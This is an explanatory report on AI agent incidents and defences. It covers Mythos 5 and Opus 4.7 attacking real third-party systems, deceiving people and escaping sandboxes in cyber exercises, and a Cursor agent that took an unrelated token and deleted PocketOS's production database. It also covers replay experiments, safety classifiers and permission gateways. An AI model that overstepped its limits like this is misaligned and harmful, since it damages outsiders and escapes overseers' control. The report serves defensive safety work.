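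Tools for reading the models' internal activity gave weak hints that Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, but Anthropic treats this evidence as inconclusive. All of this is Anthropic's analysis of its own models, though it has published the Mythos 5 transcript. It has also given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access for an investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR doesn't appear to have published the results as of early December 2026. Its October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considers only an internal risk report from August and doesn't investigate the incidents.

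### Replaying a run with different instructions

Several of these findings come from *resampling*, in which the researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed something in it, and had the model continue it many times. A second language model checked whether the model still took the harmful action in each continuation. When a continuation lasted several turns, another Claude model made up the tool results, so nothing reached a real system.

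Resampling works well for testing a specification because researchers can change one sentence while keeping everything before it the same. Rerunning a 20-hour exercise would take far more time and compute, and the model might never reach the same decision again.

The inserted text and invented tool results in a replay may not resemble what a model would really encounter. A more important limit is that the earlier part of the transcript remains, so the model may carry on partly because the transcript already shows it misbehaving. A replay therefore measures whether an instruction can stop an agent that has gone wrong, which could be harder than preventing the mistake. Anthropic couldn't check all the grading by hand and has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single rate.

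### A scope reminder that faded within three turns

In the experiment most relevant to specifications, the researchers inserted a user message telling Mythos 5 that only the systems and accounts named in its task were in scope and that it must leave everything else alone. They placed the message at different distances before points where the model had taken harmful actions, and measured how often the model stopped at once.

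| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

The reminder worked, since without it the model never stopped. But most of the decline came after a single turn. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", in which a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction. It found the same pattern in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the internal research model.

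The experiment establishes that a written rule can become less effective while its text is still available to the model, in this case only three turns back. It doesn't establish that a scope statement at the top of a prompt would be useless after a thousand turns, because it tested no distance beyond three turns, and the model was already pursuing a forbidden plan during those turns. A model that reads the scope before it has a plan may choose a different one.

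The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that an explicit instruction could last longer. In AISI's own incident in July, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real developer's project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed it after editing the summary that replaces the earlier conversation when a long run outgrows the model's memory. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even after up to 16 edits indicating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays, over as many as 50 further turns.

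Stopping 22 times out of 25 is about as good as the result from the reminder that came last in Anthropic's experiment, possibly because a summary removes the detailed record of the model's latest steps, which may be what keeps the model going. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Both teams found that Mythos 5 responded far better to direct statements than to facts from which it had to draw its own conclusions. Sixteen pieces of evidence about the developer had no measurable effect on whether it attacked, but one instruction stopped most attacks. In Anthropic's replays, realistic-looking details changed little, but a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet always stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the package by its original route. A specification should therefore state a prohibition explicitly, even where a careful reader could infer it from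 the circumstances.

Repeating the prohibition close to the action may also help. For example, every time the kitchenware shop's agent looks up a customer, the tool could return the line "Refund only the order named in this ticket" along with the record. The rule would then be among the last things the model reads before it decides. Neither team tested reminders that recur throughout a run, and a model might learn to ignore them. A refund tool that rejects any order except the one named in the ticket would still be safer.

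### Permission to end a broken task

Three of the four incidents began after the model couldn't complete its exercise as intended. The internal research model's target had shut down, the early Opus 4.6 had cut off its own target, and Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions on a target without finding the flag. A person in that position would probably have reported a fault and stopped.

Anthropic tested what would happen if the internal research model could do the same. The researchers added an instruction to its prompt saying that it could end the task with a particular command if a failure in the environment made the task impossible. It had to give a valid reason and wouldn't be penalised. Each time they replayed the run from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it ended the task within four turns.

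In replays from a later point, when the model was already considering whether the internet was real, the same permission led it to stop within ten turns in only 40% of cases. By then it had begun looking for another way to finish the exercise.

Permission to stop seems to discourage an agent from seeking workarounds in a way that a prohibition alone cannot. In another set of replays, the researchers gave the internal model only unmistakable evidence that its surroundings were real. It never attacked those systems, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated. After the line about the public internet, Mythos 5 similarly searched for a simulated registry to use instead in 22% of replays. An agent that has to produce a result, but may not produce it in the obvious way, has a reason to keep looking for exceptions. Allowing it to report honestly that the task is impossible removes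 that reason.

The early version of Opus 4.6 shows that instructions aren't enough if the tool doesn't work. It recognised that it had made its task impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than the others, largely because of those attempts. It would be fairer to count much of the incident as a failure of tool authority, since the agent could reach strangers' computers but had no working way to end the run.

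A stop rule should therefore name the condition, supply a working way to stop, and make clear that stopping is acceptable. The shop's rule about injuries gives its agent someone to hand over to, but the shop has no rule for an order system that keeps returning errors. An agent told to resolve every ticket might then start guessing at order details. A rule such as "If the order system fails twice, mark the ticket 'system fault' and end. This counts as handling it correctly" would cover that case. Before relying on the rule, the shop should turn off the order system and check that the ticket closes.

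### Telling Opus 4.7 that it had no authorisation

Opus 4.7 had a different problem: it usually recognised that the company was real but thought it had permission to attack it. When questioned during the replayed attack, it said the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation to access the system 75% of the time. It reasoned that because the company had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network, the organisers must have arranged for the company to take part.

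The researchers gave Opus 4.7 different pieces of information just before the attack and recorded what it did to the real company's system.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, get past a login or scan the system | Any action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
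| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, as one would expect if the model already accepted this, but information about permission made a large difference. The model mistakenly treated access as authorisation, and a sentence in the prompt could have corrected that.

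The model could also identify its mistake when asked specific questions. After it had claimed to be authorised, the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system. It conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted. Without such questions, it raised the issue in only 1.5% of replays. The check on tool calls by She and colleagues also did better with specific questions. A specification can require the agent to answer such a question before it acts on anything its task didn't name: "Quote the instruction that puts this system in scope. If there is none, stop." Software could then check whether the quoted words appear in the instructions.

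### Would a scope statement have prevented the incidents?

Anthropic's July suggestion looks right for Opus 4.7, which responded strongly to information about permission, but doubtful for Mythos 5. The reminder experiment is inconclusive because it started from a run already in progress, but Anthropic later built simulated exercises that stated the scope from the beginning. A misconfiguration made each exercise impossible to solve within that scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs.

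That figure probably overstates the risk in ordinary use, because the model that ran the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often real tasks combine an impossible goal with an open route around it. Even so, the figure casts doubt on the idea that stating the scope would have been enough for this model.

AISI's incident supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, as it normally did at the time. Mythos 5 still took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and in the worst case called the people it was deceiving "personas". So the behaviour didn't require a misconfigured network that the testers had overlooked. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports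 that AISI hadn't told the models to avoid the internet, so it's unclear how a clearer prompt would have changed the result.

Some of AISI's exercises did state a limit, but it mistakenly ruled out the network that the intended solution needed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route in 7 of 10 such runs. The model could not both complete the task and obey the limit, and it usually put the task first. The prompt could have included a rule for this situation too, such as "If the limits make the task impossible, report that and stop."

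The false sentence is easy to correct, and the July report considered whether telling the models that they did have internet access would have changed their behaviour. A better option is to state what should be true and what to do if it isn't. "You have no internet access" gives a model grounds to explain away any sign to the contrary. "You should have no internet access; if you reach a public address, stop and report it" instructs the model to stop when it sees such a sign. Mythos 5 might still have treated the address as a replica, so software should also detect when a model reaches a public address. Anthropic has since installed monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

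The kitchenware shop needs the same care when it tests its agent on old tickets. If the prompt says "This is a test and no money will move" but someone has left the live payment login in place, the agent has a reason to be careless with real refunds. The shop gains nothing from that sentence, since it wants to know how the agent behaves when refunds are real.

### Newer models and the question of training

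In the simulated exercises with a stated scope, Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Both rates are far below Mythos 5's 82% but higher than those of the earlier models. Opus 4.6 did so in 21% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 22%, even though both had been involved in real incidents. Mythos 5 seems to have been unusually bad, and its successors have returned to roughly the earlier range on this test. The trend was clearer in a separate set of tasks that could be completed only by probing the limits of a sandbox, where Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

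Järviniemi and colleagues also measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the stated scope, using 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly cited scope or harm. These reasons matter to anyone relying on a written rule, because an agent that stops only at obstacles will go further as it becomes more capable.

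The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that AISI was testing their alignment, so AISI can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. Anthropic has a similar difficulty with its own exercises, in which its newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

Training at least partly explains Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic had training tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded a model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks, and another without them but with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it, but the company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with a wider set of such tasks averaged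 about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale where lower is better, while the released model averaged 4.1.

This limits what we can expect a prompt to achieve. People who use a model inherit whatever it has learned about when to give up. They usually can't inspect this, but they can test it by giving the agent a few tasks it can't complete within its limits and seeing whether it says so. For example, the shop could ask its agent to refund an order that doesn't exist. If the agent invents an order number, it will need enforced limits regardless of its prompt.

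### Which gates would have stopped the runs

Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that come with its released models, because they would interfere with measuring what a model can do. For its September report, Anthropic applied several of these safeguards to the transcripts of the three incidents disclosed in July.

The classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity would have stopped all three. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, well before the models reached the internet, probably because the instructions described an attack. But they would also have blocked a properly isolated exercise, because they can't distinguish an authorised attack from an unauthorised one. That is acceptable for a public product, but a company that needs its agent to carry out security tests must find a different safeguard.

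The classifier behind auto mode, a Claude Code setting that judges each proposed action before it runs, would have been effective in two of the three cases. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. After a denial, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again. But the classifier would have denied only 7% of the internal research model's actions. Anthropic suggests that this run looked too much like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier had been instructed not to block. Nobody had given the classifier a list of the systems that belonged to the exercise, so it was missing the same requirement as the agent.

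How a gate handles a flagged action can matter as much as how often it flags one. A single flag from the cyber classifiers ends the session, whereas auto mode denies one action and lets the agent continue, but prompts the user after three denials in a row. If a gate flagged 7% of actions independently and ended the run at the first flag, only about 3% of runs would get through fifty actions. The flags wouldn't be fully independent in practice, and stopping at every flag would also end many harmless runs. Pausing a run for human review would be a reasonable compromise where a mistake could affect outsiders.

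One of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the same false premise as the agent. Reviewers share this kind of blind spot when they rely on the same account of events. A list of permitted addresses avoids the problem because it applies regardless of the agent's reasons.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) likewise concludes that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves, and AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these exercises. Anthropic and Irregular relied on isolation without confirming that it was in place. A script could have tried to contact a public address from every machine in the exercise, including those the model might take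 over, and blocked the run if any attempt succeeded. The kitchenware shop can run a similar check before a trial by requesting a one-cent refund to its own card and waiting to see whether the money arrives.

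## Written rules and an overpowered credential: the PocketOS database deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was part of Cursor, a commercial code editor, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Its written rules prohibited guessing and running destructive commands, and nobody had asked it to delete anything.

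Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X while the data was still missing. Railway, which hosted the database, confirmed the central facts a few days later. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), so information about what happened inside the editor comes largely from Crane.

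### The sequence of events

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the system where changes shouldn't affect customers. According to Crane, it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It sent Railway a single deletion request from the command line. Nine seconds later the production database was gone, apparently along with its backups. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

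Crane's post dates the deletion to the afternoon of Friday 24 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page give the same date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, implies 25 April by calling Sunday the day after the incident. Friday is much more likely, because Crane wrote on Saturday that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon".

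### The rules, the token and the missing confirmation

One of the written rules was "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" Another, which the agent quoted afterwards, prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and a request to Railway isn't a git command, so this rule didn't literally cover the deletion. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, for which Crane shared his screen, describes the project's rules file as prohibiting destructive commands in general, but that is a paraphrase and may refer to the same git rule.

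Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and writes that nothing warned him it could do more. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's side, explains that the token had account scope, the broadest level, which covers everything the account can reach. Railway's project tokens can be limited to one environment, contrary to what Crane wrote, but he was right that tokens couldn't be limited to one kind of operation. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* reports, from a trial of Railway's token settings, that even the narrowest token can delete volumes in its environment.

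Railway's API carried out the deletion at once without asking for confirmation. The dashboard asked for confirmation and kept deleted data for 48 hours. Another customer had deleted the wrong production volume through the API earlier, on 13 April (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard and that the deletion was permanent.

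Crane therefore falsely believed that the token could only manage domains and that the backups didn't depend on the volume. Both beliefs were model gaps, and he couldn't have warned the agent about dangers he didn't know about.

### Why the confession explains little

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It listed the rules it had broken and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this as the agent's testimony about its own failure.

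A language model can write such an answer without any access to what caused its earlier action. The rules, the deletion request and Crane's complaint were probably in the text it was reading, and any capable model could have matched them to one another. The question also invited an apology, and Live Science points out that AI agents can be sycophantic. The agent cited the git rule against itself, although the rule's wording didn't cover what it had done. ServiceNow asked Crane whether the answer came from the original session or from a fresh one he had asked to interpret events. An answer from a fresh session would be even weaker evidence, but even the original session could only reconstruct its reasons.

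The remark about staging may still be true, and that matters for prevention, because a rule protecting production data wouldn't have stopped the agent if it believed the volume belonged to staging. What the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence of what it believed. Replays like those Anthropic ran on its cyber incidents, with the volume clearly labelled "production", would be better still.

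### A more precise rule

"Never guess" is hard to follow because an agent acting on a false belief may not notice that it is guessing. A more useful rule would name the operation: "Never delete a volume, database or backup, in any environment or by any method. Describe the deletion you want and wait." This rule would apply even if the agent mistook production for staging.

Its effect depends on what the rules file already contained. If the file's only specific prohibition was about git, the requirements had a gap, and closing it might well have prevented the deletion. In Anthropic's replays, a direct prohibition worked every time on Opus 4.7, but it came just before the action, whereas an agent usually reads a project's rules at the start of a session. If the file already prohibited all destructive commands, the agent broke a rule that covered the case, and better wording would probably have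 helped less. A single run isn't enough to estimate the size of the effect.

### A stop rule for credential errors

A stop rule could have halted the agent before it had either a token or a plan to use it. An example of such a rule is "If a login or token fails, stop and report it. Do not look for another credential."

Anthropic had already seen the behaviour that this rule addresses. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which it published before the deletion, describes an agent that met a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. It also warns that agents sometimes mistake a shared resource for a test one. The system card for Opus 4.6 noted an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings". Another Anthropic report on the model, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, mentions "aggressive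 acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use.

The stop rule looks more promising than the ban on deletion, mainly because it applies earlier. Anthropic's replays of a broken security exercise used a different model, but they suggest that an agent is easier to stop when it first meets a fault than once it is pursuing a workaround. Software could also enforce the rule, since it can detect many failed logins and pause the agent. If the mismatch produced an ordinary error message, such a pause would almost certainly have prevented the search for a token.

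The drawback would be more interruptions, since login errors are common in test environments. If the agent stopped three times a week and each stop took five minutes to resolve, that would add up to 13 hours a year, not much more than the full day Crane spent helping customers reconstruct their bookings.

### A token limited to staging

If the agent had used a token that covered only staging, Railway should have rejected a request to delete a production volume. This is the most certain of the four effects, though the agent's answer suggests that the two environments may have shared a volume ID. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says whether the environments shared one, or how Railway would have treated a staging token if so.

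But giving the agent a staging token wouldn't have removed the domain token from the disk. The agent was already looking beyond the credentials it had and might still have found the same file. PocketOS probably couldn't have restricted the domain token to staging either, because the domains that customers visit normally belong to production. A project token for production would have protected the company's other projects but left this database exposed.

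The staging token would therefore have prevented the deletion only if the agent couldn't reach a broader one. PocketOS could have kept the domain token in a secrets manager that the agent couldn't open, or run the agent on a machine that didn't hold the token. A token that allowed only domain changes would also have protected the database, but Railway didn't offer one. An agent that misused such a token could still have taken a website offline, but that is usually much easier to repair than a deleted database.

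### A confirmation gate on deletion

Crane argues that destructive operations should require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. His first example, typing the volume's name, may not qualify, because an agent with access to the API can probably look up the name. A text message to a person would be better, because it would have delayed the deletion and Crane would probably have refused a request he hadn't expected.

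He might also have approved it without reading it properly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it, and the share fell to about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

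The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Crane. A prompt that appears only for deletions should also receive more attention than the fiftieth routine one. But it would need to be informative and hard to misread, such as "This deletes the production database and its backups." A busy founder wouldn't learn much from "Delete volume 3d2c42fb?"

An automatic gate would probably have done better than a routine prompt. In the same experiment, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. Most of the misses Anthropic examined involved something the user had said that looked like consent. By Crane's account, he had said nothing about deleting data, so his case should have been easier to catch than those. The classifier also doesn't receive the agent's explanations,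 so the agent couldn't have influenced its decision by saying the volume was "only staging". It might have missed the search for a token, because Claude Code's built-in file searches don't go through the classifier.

Cursor has its own gates, and Crane complains that its advertised "Destructive Guardrails" failed. The Daily WTF responds that Cursor requires approval for actions by outside tools unless users put those tools on an allowlist, and assumes that PocketOS had switched such protections off. But the rule it describes applies to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, and this agent used an ordinary command line. Neither source establishes whether Cursor prompted anyone to approve the command, so the gate may have failed or somebody may have disabled it.

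### Why a later check would have been too late

A check on an irreversible action has to happen before the action runs. A review of the finished work could not have saved the database, and might not even have revealed the problem, since deleting a volume changes no code and the staging task could still have passed its tests. Crane noticed the loss quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. That would have been soon enough under the dashboard's 48-hour delay, but this deletion took effect immediately.

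The Daily WTF doubts that an API should require confirmation, because most cloud providers treat a valid credential as sufficient evidence of intent. Delaying the deletion largely avoids this objection, since scripts can still request deletions without waiting for a person, and the provider keeps the data for a while in case someone objects. The extra storage costs money, and some data must be deleted promptly for legal reasons, but the delay doesn't depend on anyone judging the request correctly beforehand. The kitchenware shop could likewise hold each refund for a day before paying it.

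### Recovery and later changes

PocketOS first restored its three-month-old backup. Crane spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while customers arrived to collect cars that the companies had no record of. Some recent subscribers were still being billed but no longer had accounts in the restored database.

On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. According to Leib, he and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said publicly that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. The data had survived, but PocketOS couldn't have relied on that. For more than 30 hours, Railway couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and its employee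 had told antjanlaban that the same kind of deletion was permanent.

Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to API deletions and also delays the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab promised to make the token levels clearer, and recommends connecting agents through Railway's own Model Context Protocol server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. His claim that this makes it impossible "for an agent to go rogue" is too strong, because an agent that also has a command line and finds a token on disk can bypass the server, much as this one bypassed the dashboard.

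In September, Railway introduced commands for restoring a database to an earlier moment (*Changelog #0306*, 2026). The restored copy runs as a separate service and leaves the original intact, so an agent that picks the wrong moment can try again. Railway doesn't present this feature as a response to the incident. Anthropic made its automatic gate the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

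## Deriving an agent's permissions from its task

Railway's tokens could not be limited to domain changes, so the credential that PocketOS's agent found could also delete a database. Even with finer settings, someone would have had to decide which permissions each job needed. Companies rarely do this even for people. They give employees the permissions of a role, such as support or accounting, and trust them to use only what the day's work requires. An agent with the same role gets all of those permissions for every task.

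### Can a system prompt be a security control?

Many security specialists think written instructions can't safely make up for excess permissions. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises against using a system prompt as a security control. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. They write that "The model is never the control", because a rule is gone once someone talks the model out of it. They recommend applying the user's own access rights when the agent fetches data, so that forbidden records never reach the model, and denying every tool call unless a policy allows it. AWS calls such an arrangement a "security box" that sits outside the agent and enforces fixed rules, though it expects that specialised AI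 agents may eventually replace some of them.

An apparent permission setting may be only a written rule. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) classifies the ways agents let users set permissions, and it includes a category for systems with no known enforcement beyond the agent's own effort to comply.

Denying an agent everything by default still requires a policy on what to allow, and somebody has to derive that policy from what people want. The user's own access rights are often too broad to serve as the policy. A manager may be entitled to export the whole customer database, but a request to summarise last week's orders gives the agent no reason to do so. Huryn's advice to enforce important constraints in software doesn't specify which constraints a particular task needs.

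These positions are compatible, because Rittenhouse and Johnson object to relying on the model to enforce a limit, while the reply is about how people decide what the limit should be. A statement of intent can determine the limits as long as something other than the agent enforces them.

Sources disagree more about whether this is practical for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for role-level permissions because nobody could reissue a person's access for each piece of work. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can compute the permissions when it assigns the task. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, considers this unachievable at scale because assignments change hourly while access policies change slowly. But one of Kanchi's defences, a program that compares every call with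 the current assignment without changing the underlying permissions, has much the same effect.

### From a request to a certificate

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, built a gateway that derives limits from each request to prevent *intent-tool mismatch*, in which an agent proposes a call that its account may make but that the user's current request does not justify. For example, an agent may have permission to read, export, create and delete records because different jobs need different permissions. If a user asks for a summary and the agent starts an export, perhaps following an instruction in a document, a check on the account's permissions will allow the export.

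The gateway sits between the agent and the application. It first turns the user's request, such as "Show me this period's records and summarize any anomalies," into an *intent certificate*, a short-lived record of what the request allows. Fixed rules, a language model or both can fill in the certificate's fields, using only the user's authenticated message and trusted details about it. Attachments, web pages and tool results may influence the agent's plan, but they can't add anything to the certificate.

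A sample certificate in the paper would suit this request. It allows reading and summarising, and forbids creating, updating, deleting, exporting and administration. It covers records from 10 to 17 June 2026 and expires after five minutes. It also contains a confidence score of 0.86 and the least restrictive outcome the gateway may choose.

From the certificate the gateway computes a *session policy*, a temporary set of permissions that can only narrow those the account already has:

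P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a).

Here *u* is the request, *a* is the application that holds the credential, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". Ideally, the session policy would leave the agent able to cause as few effects as possible while still doing the job:

minimise |Effects(P)|, subject to Utility(u, P) ≥ θ and P ⪯ P_static(a),

where θ is the lowest acceptable usefulness. The gateway only approximates this. It sorts requests into ten broad classes, one of which is "unknown", and applies fixed rules about which tools, records and kinds of review go with each class.

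The gateway then filters the list of tools that the model receives. For this request, the export, create and delete tools disappear. But an agent might still call a hidden tool by name, or use a visible one too broadly, so the gateway also applies a *consistency check* to every proposed call. The call passes if

Class(t) ⊆ I⁺, Class(t) ∩ I⁻ = ∅, B_R(x) = 1 and B_E(ê) = 1.

Class(*t*) is the set of action types that tool *t* performs, and I⁺ and I⁻ are the sets of types the certificate allows and forbids. B_R equals 1 if the arguments *x* stay within the certificate's limits on records. B_E equals 1 if *ê*, a cautious estimate of the call's effect, stays within the certificate's limits on effects.

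| What the agent proposes | What the gateway finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read the records for 10 to 17 June | Everything is within the certificate | Runs |
| Read the records for the whole year | The dates exceed the limit | Denied |
| Export the week's records | The certificate forbids exporting | Denied, although the account may export |
| Export them because an attachment demands it | The attachment cannot change the certificate | Denied |
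| Read the records again ten minutes later | The certificate has expired | Denied until the gateway issues a new one |

If a call fails the check, the gateway refuses it or asks the user a question. If the call passes, the gateway may run it at once, save it as a draft for a person to review, calculate its impact first, or ask for confirmation. The gateway asks a question when confidence is low, and it never runs high-risk actions such as deletion immediately. If the user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete whichever one the user approves, the gateway first issues a certificate for searching. It issues another for deletion only after the user has picked a record.

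### What the gateway guarantees

The agent cannot exceed the account's existing permissions, even if the certificate is flawed or an attacker controls the model that writes it, because every accepted call must also pass the ordinary permission check. Zhu and Wang prove this by assuming that every call goes through the gateway. A command-line request like the PocketOS agent's could bypass the gateway.

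The gateway keeps the agent within the user's *request* only if the certificate is no broader than what the user asked for and the gateway's estimate of each call's effects covers what really happens. If a certificate for the summary request wrongly allows exporting, neither the account's permissions nor the consistency check will stop the export. The gateway would then be enforcing a certificate with a requirement gap. If its estimate for deleting a customer omitted the invoices that are deleted with the customer, it would have a model gap.

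A similar design, *ToolFence* (2026), protects the step that sets the agent's limits. The model that derives these limits sees only the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, and software overwrites the model's claims about what each tool does. This keeps malicious documents from widening the limits, but it can't supply anything the user left out of the request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that ask for or predict user preferences that the task description may omit.

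### Tests with prepared certificates

Zhu and Wang first tested the gateway on 176 synthetic tasks, of which 102 were harmless and 74 were attacks or ambiguous requests. A fixed program, rather than a language model, proposed the calls. In the main condition, the researchers supplied a correct certificate for each task.

A task counted as a failure if an unjustified high-risk tool stayed visible to the agent or if the gateway accepted a call that didn't fit the request. All 74 attack or ambiguous tasks failed without certificates, and none failed with them. But no unsafe action ran to completion in either condition, because the underlying layer, OpenPort, already turned risky writes into drafts. The certificates improved which tools the agent could see and which drafts reached a reviewer.

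The certificates also changed how the gateway handled harmless tasks. It completed 44 of the 102 outright with or without them. The other 58 all became drafts for review without certificates, whereas with them 44 became drafts and 14 led to a question.

The researchers wrote the tasks, the certificates and the scoring rules, so this test mainly shows that the software follows its own rules. It can't measure how often a real request would produce a correct certificate.

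### Tests with real models

Three open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-Next-80B, then wrote the certificates themselves. On 55 tasks each, they identified the type of action correctly in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact records in only 18% to 58%. GPT-OSS identified records best but marked 86% of high-risk requests for immediate execution. The gateway's fixed rules override that choice, but they can't supply a missing record number or amount.

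In the next 306 trials, the models also acted as the agent. In 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the gateway accepted 40 drafts that didn't fit the request but completed no unsafe actions. In 24 of those drafts, the amount was larger than the user had asked for, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak. In the other 16, a tool description disguised a deletion as the creation of a record. A reviewer could still reject these drafts, but each takes time to read, and the reviewer may approve a misleading one.

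In the 108 trials with harmless requests, the agents completed no request outright. Thirty-six trials ended in drafts for review, 67 in malformed calls, and the rest in questions or an unrecognised action. The absence of unsafe actions is therefore weak evidence that the gateway can tell safe actions from unsafe ones. The study also didn't test the same models without certificates, so it can't show how much the certificates contributed.

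According to a later recalculation from the recorded trials, stricter rules for reading amounts and record names would have removed all 40 unsuitable drafts but also cut the useful drafts from 36 to 15. Zhu and Wang devised those rules after seeing the failures, so the rules may do worse on new tasks. The models were far from the strongest available in 2026, and stronger ones would probably extract limits more accurately. An organisation should still test its own certificates on real requests before relying on them.

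### Does hiding tools help?

In a separate test with 54 attack tasks per model, the share of unsafe proposals ranged from 50% to 93% across models. Filtering the tool list lowered that range to 44% to 70%, and adding the consistency check stopped the gateway from accepting any unsafe proposals. Filtering alone is therefore a weak defence, but it may still lead models to make fewer unsafe proposals.

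Kanchi's experiments give better evidence of that effect. Two agents each prepared a software release on a shared platform, and each had permission to cancel the other's jobs but was not assigned to do so. Kanchi varied whether the agent's list of possible actions included one against the other agent, whether the list stated what the agent would gain, and whether the agents were competing for reward. The cancellation tool remained available throughout.

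When the list left the action out, none of the three models took it in any of the 52 runs per condition. When the list included the action and stated the gain, and the agents were competing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never took such an action in 100 runs across two environments, but their stated reasons for declining were usually harm or fairness rather than the limits of their assignment. A developer can therefore encourage unwanted actions by listing everything the agent's account can do.

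### Whose intent counts

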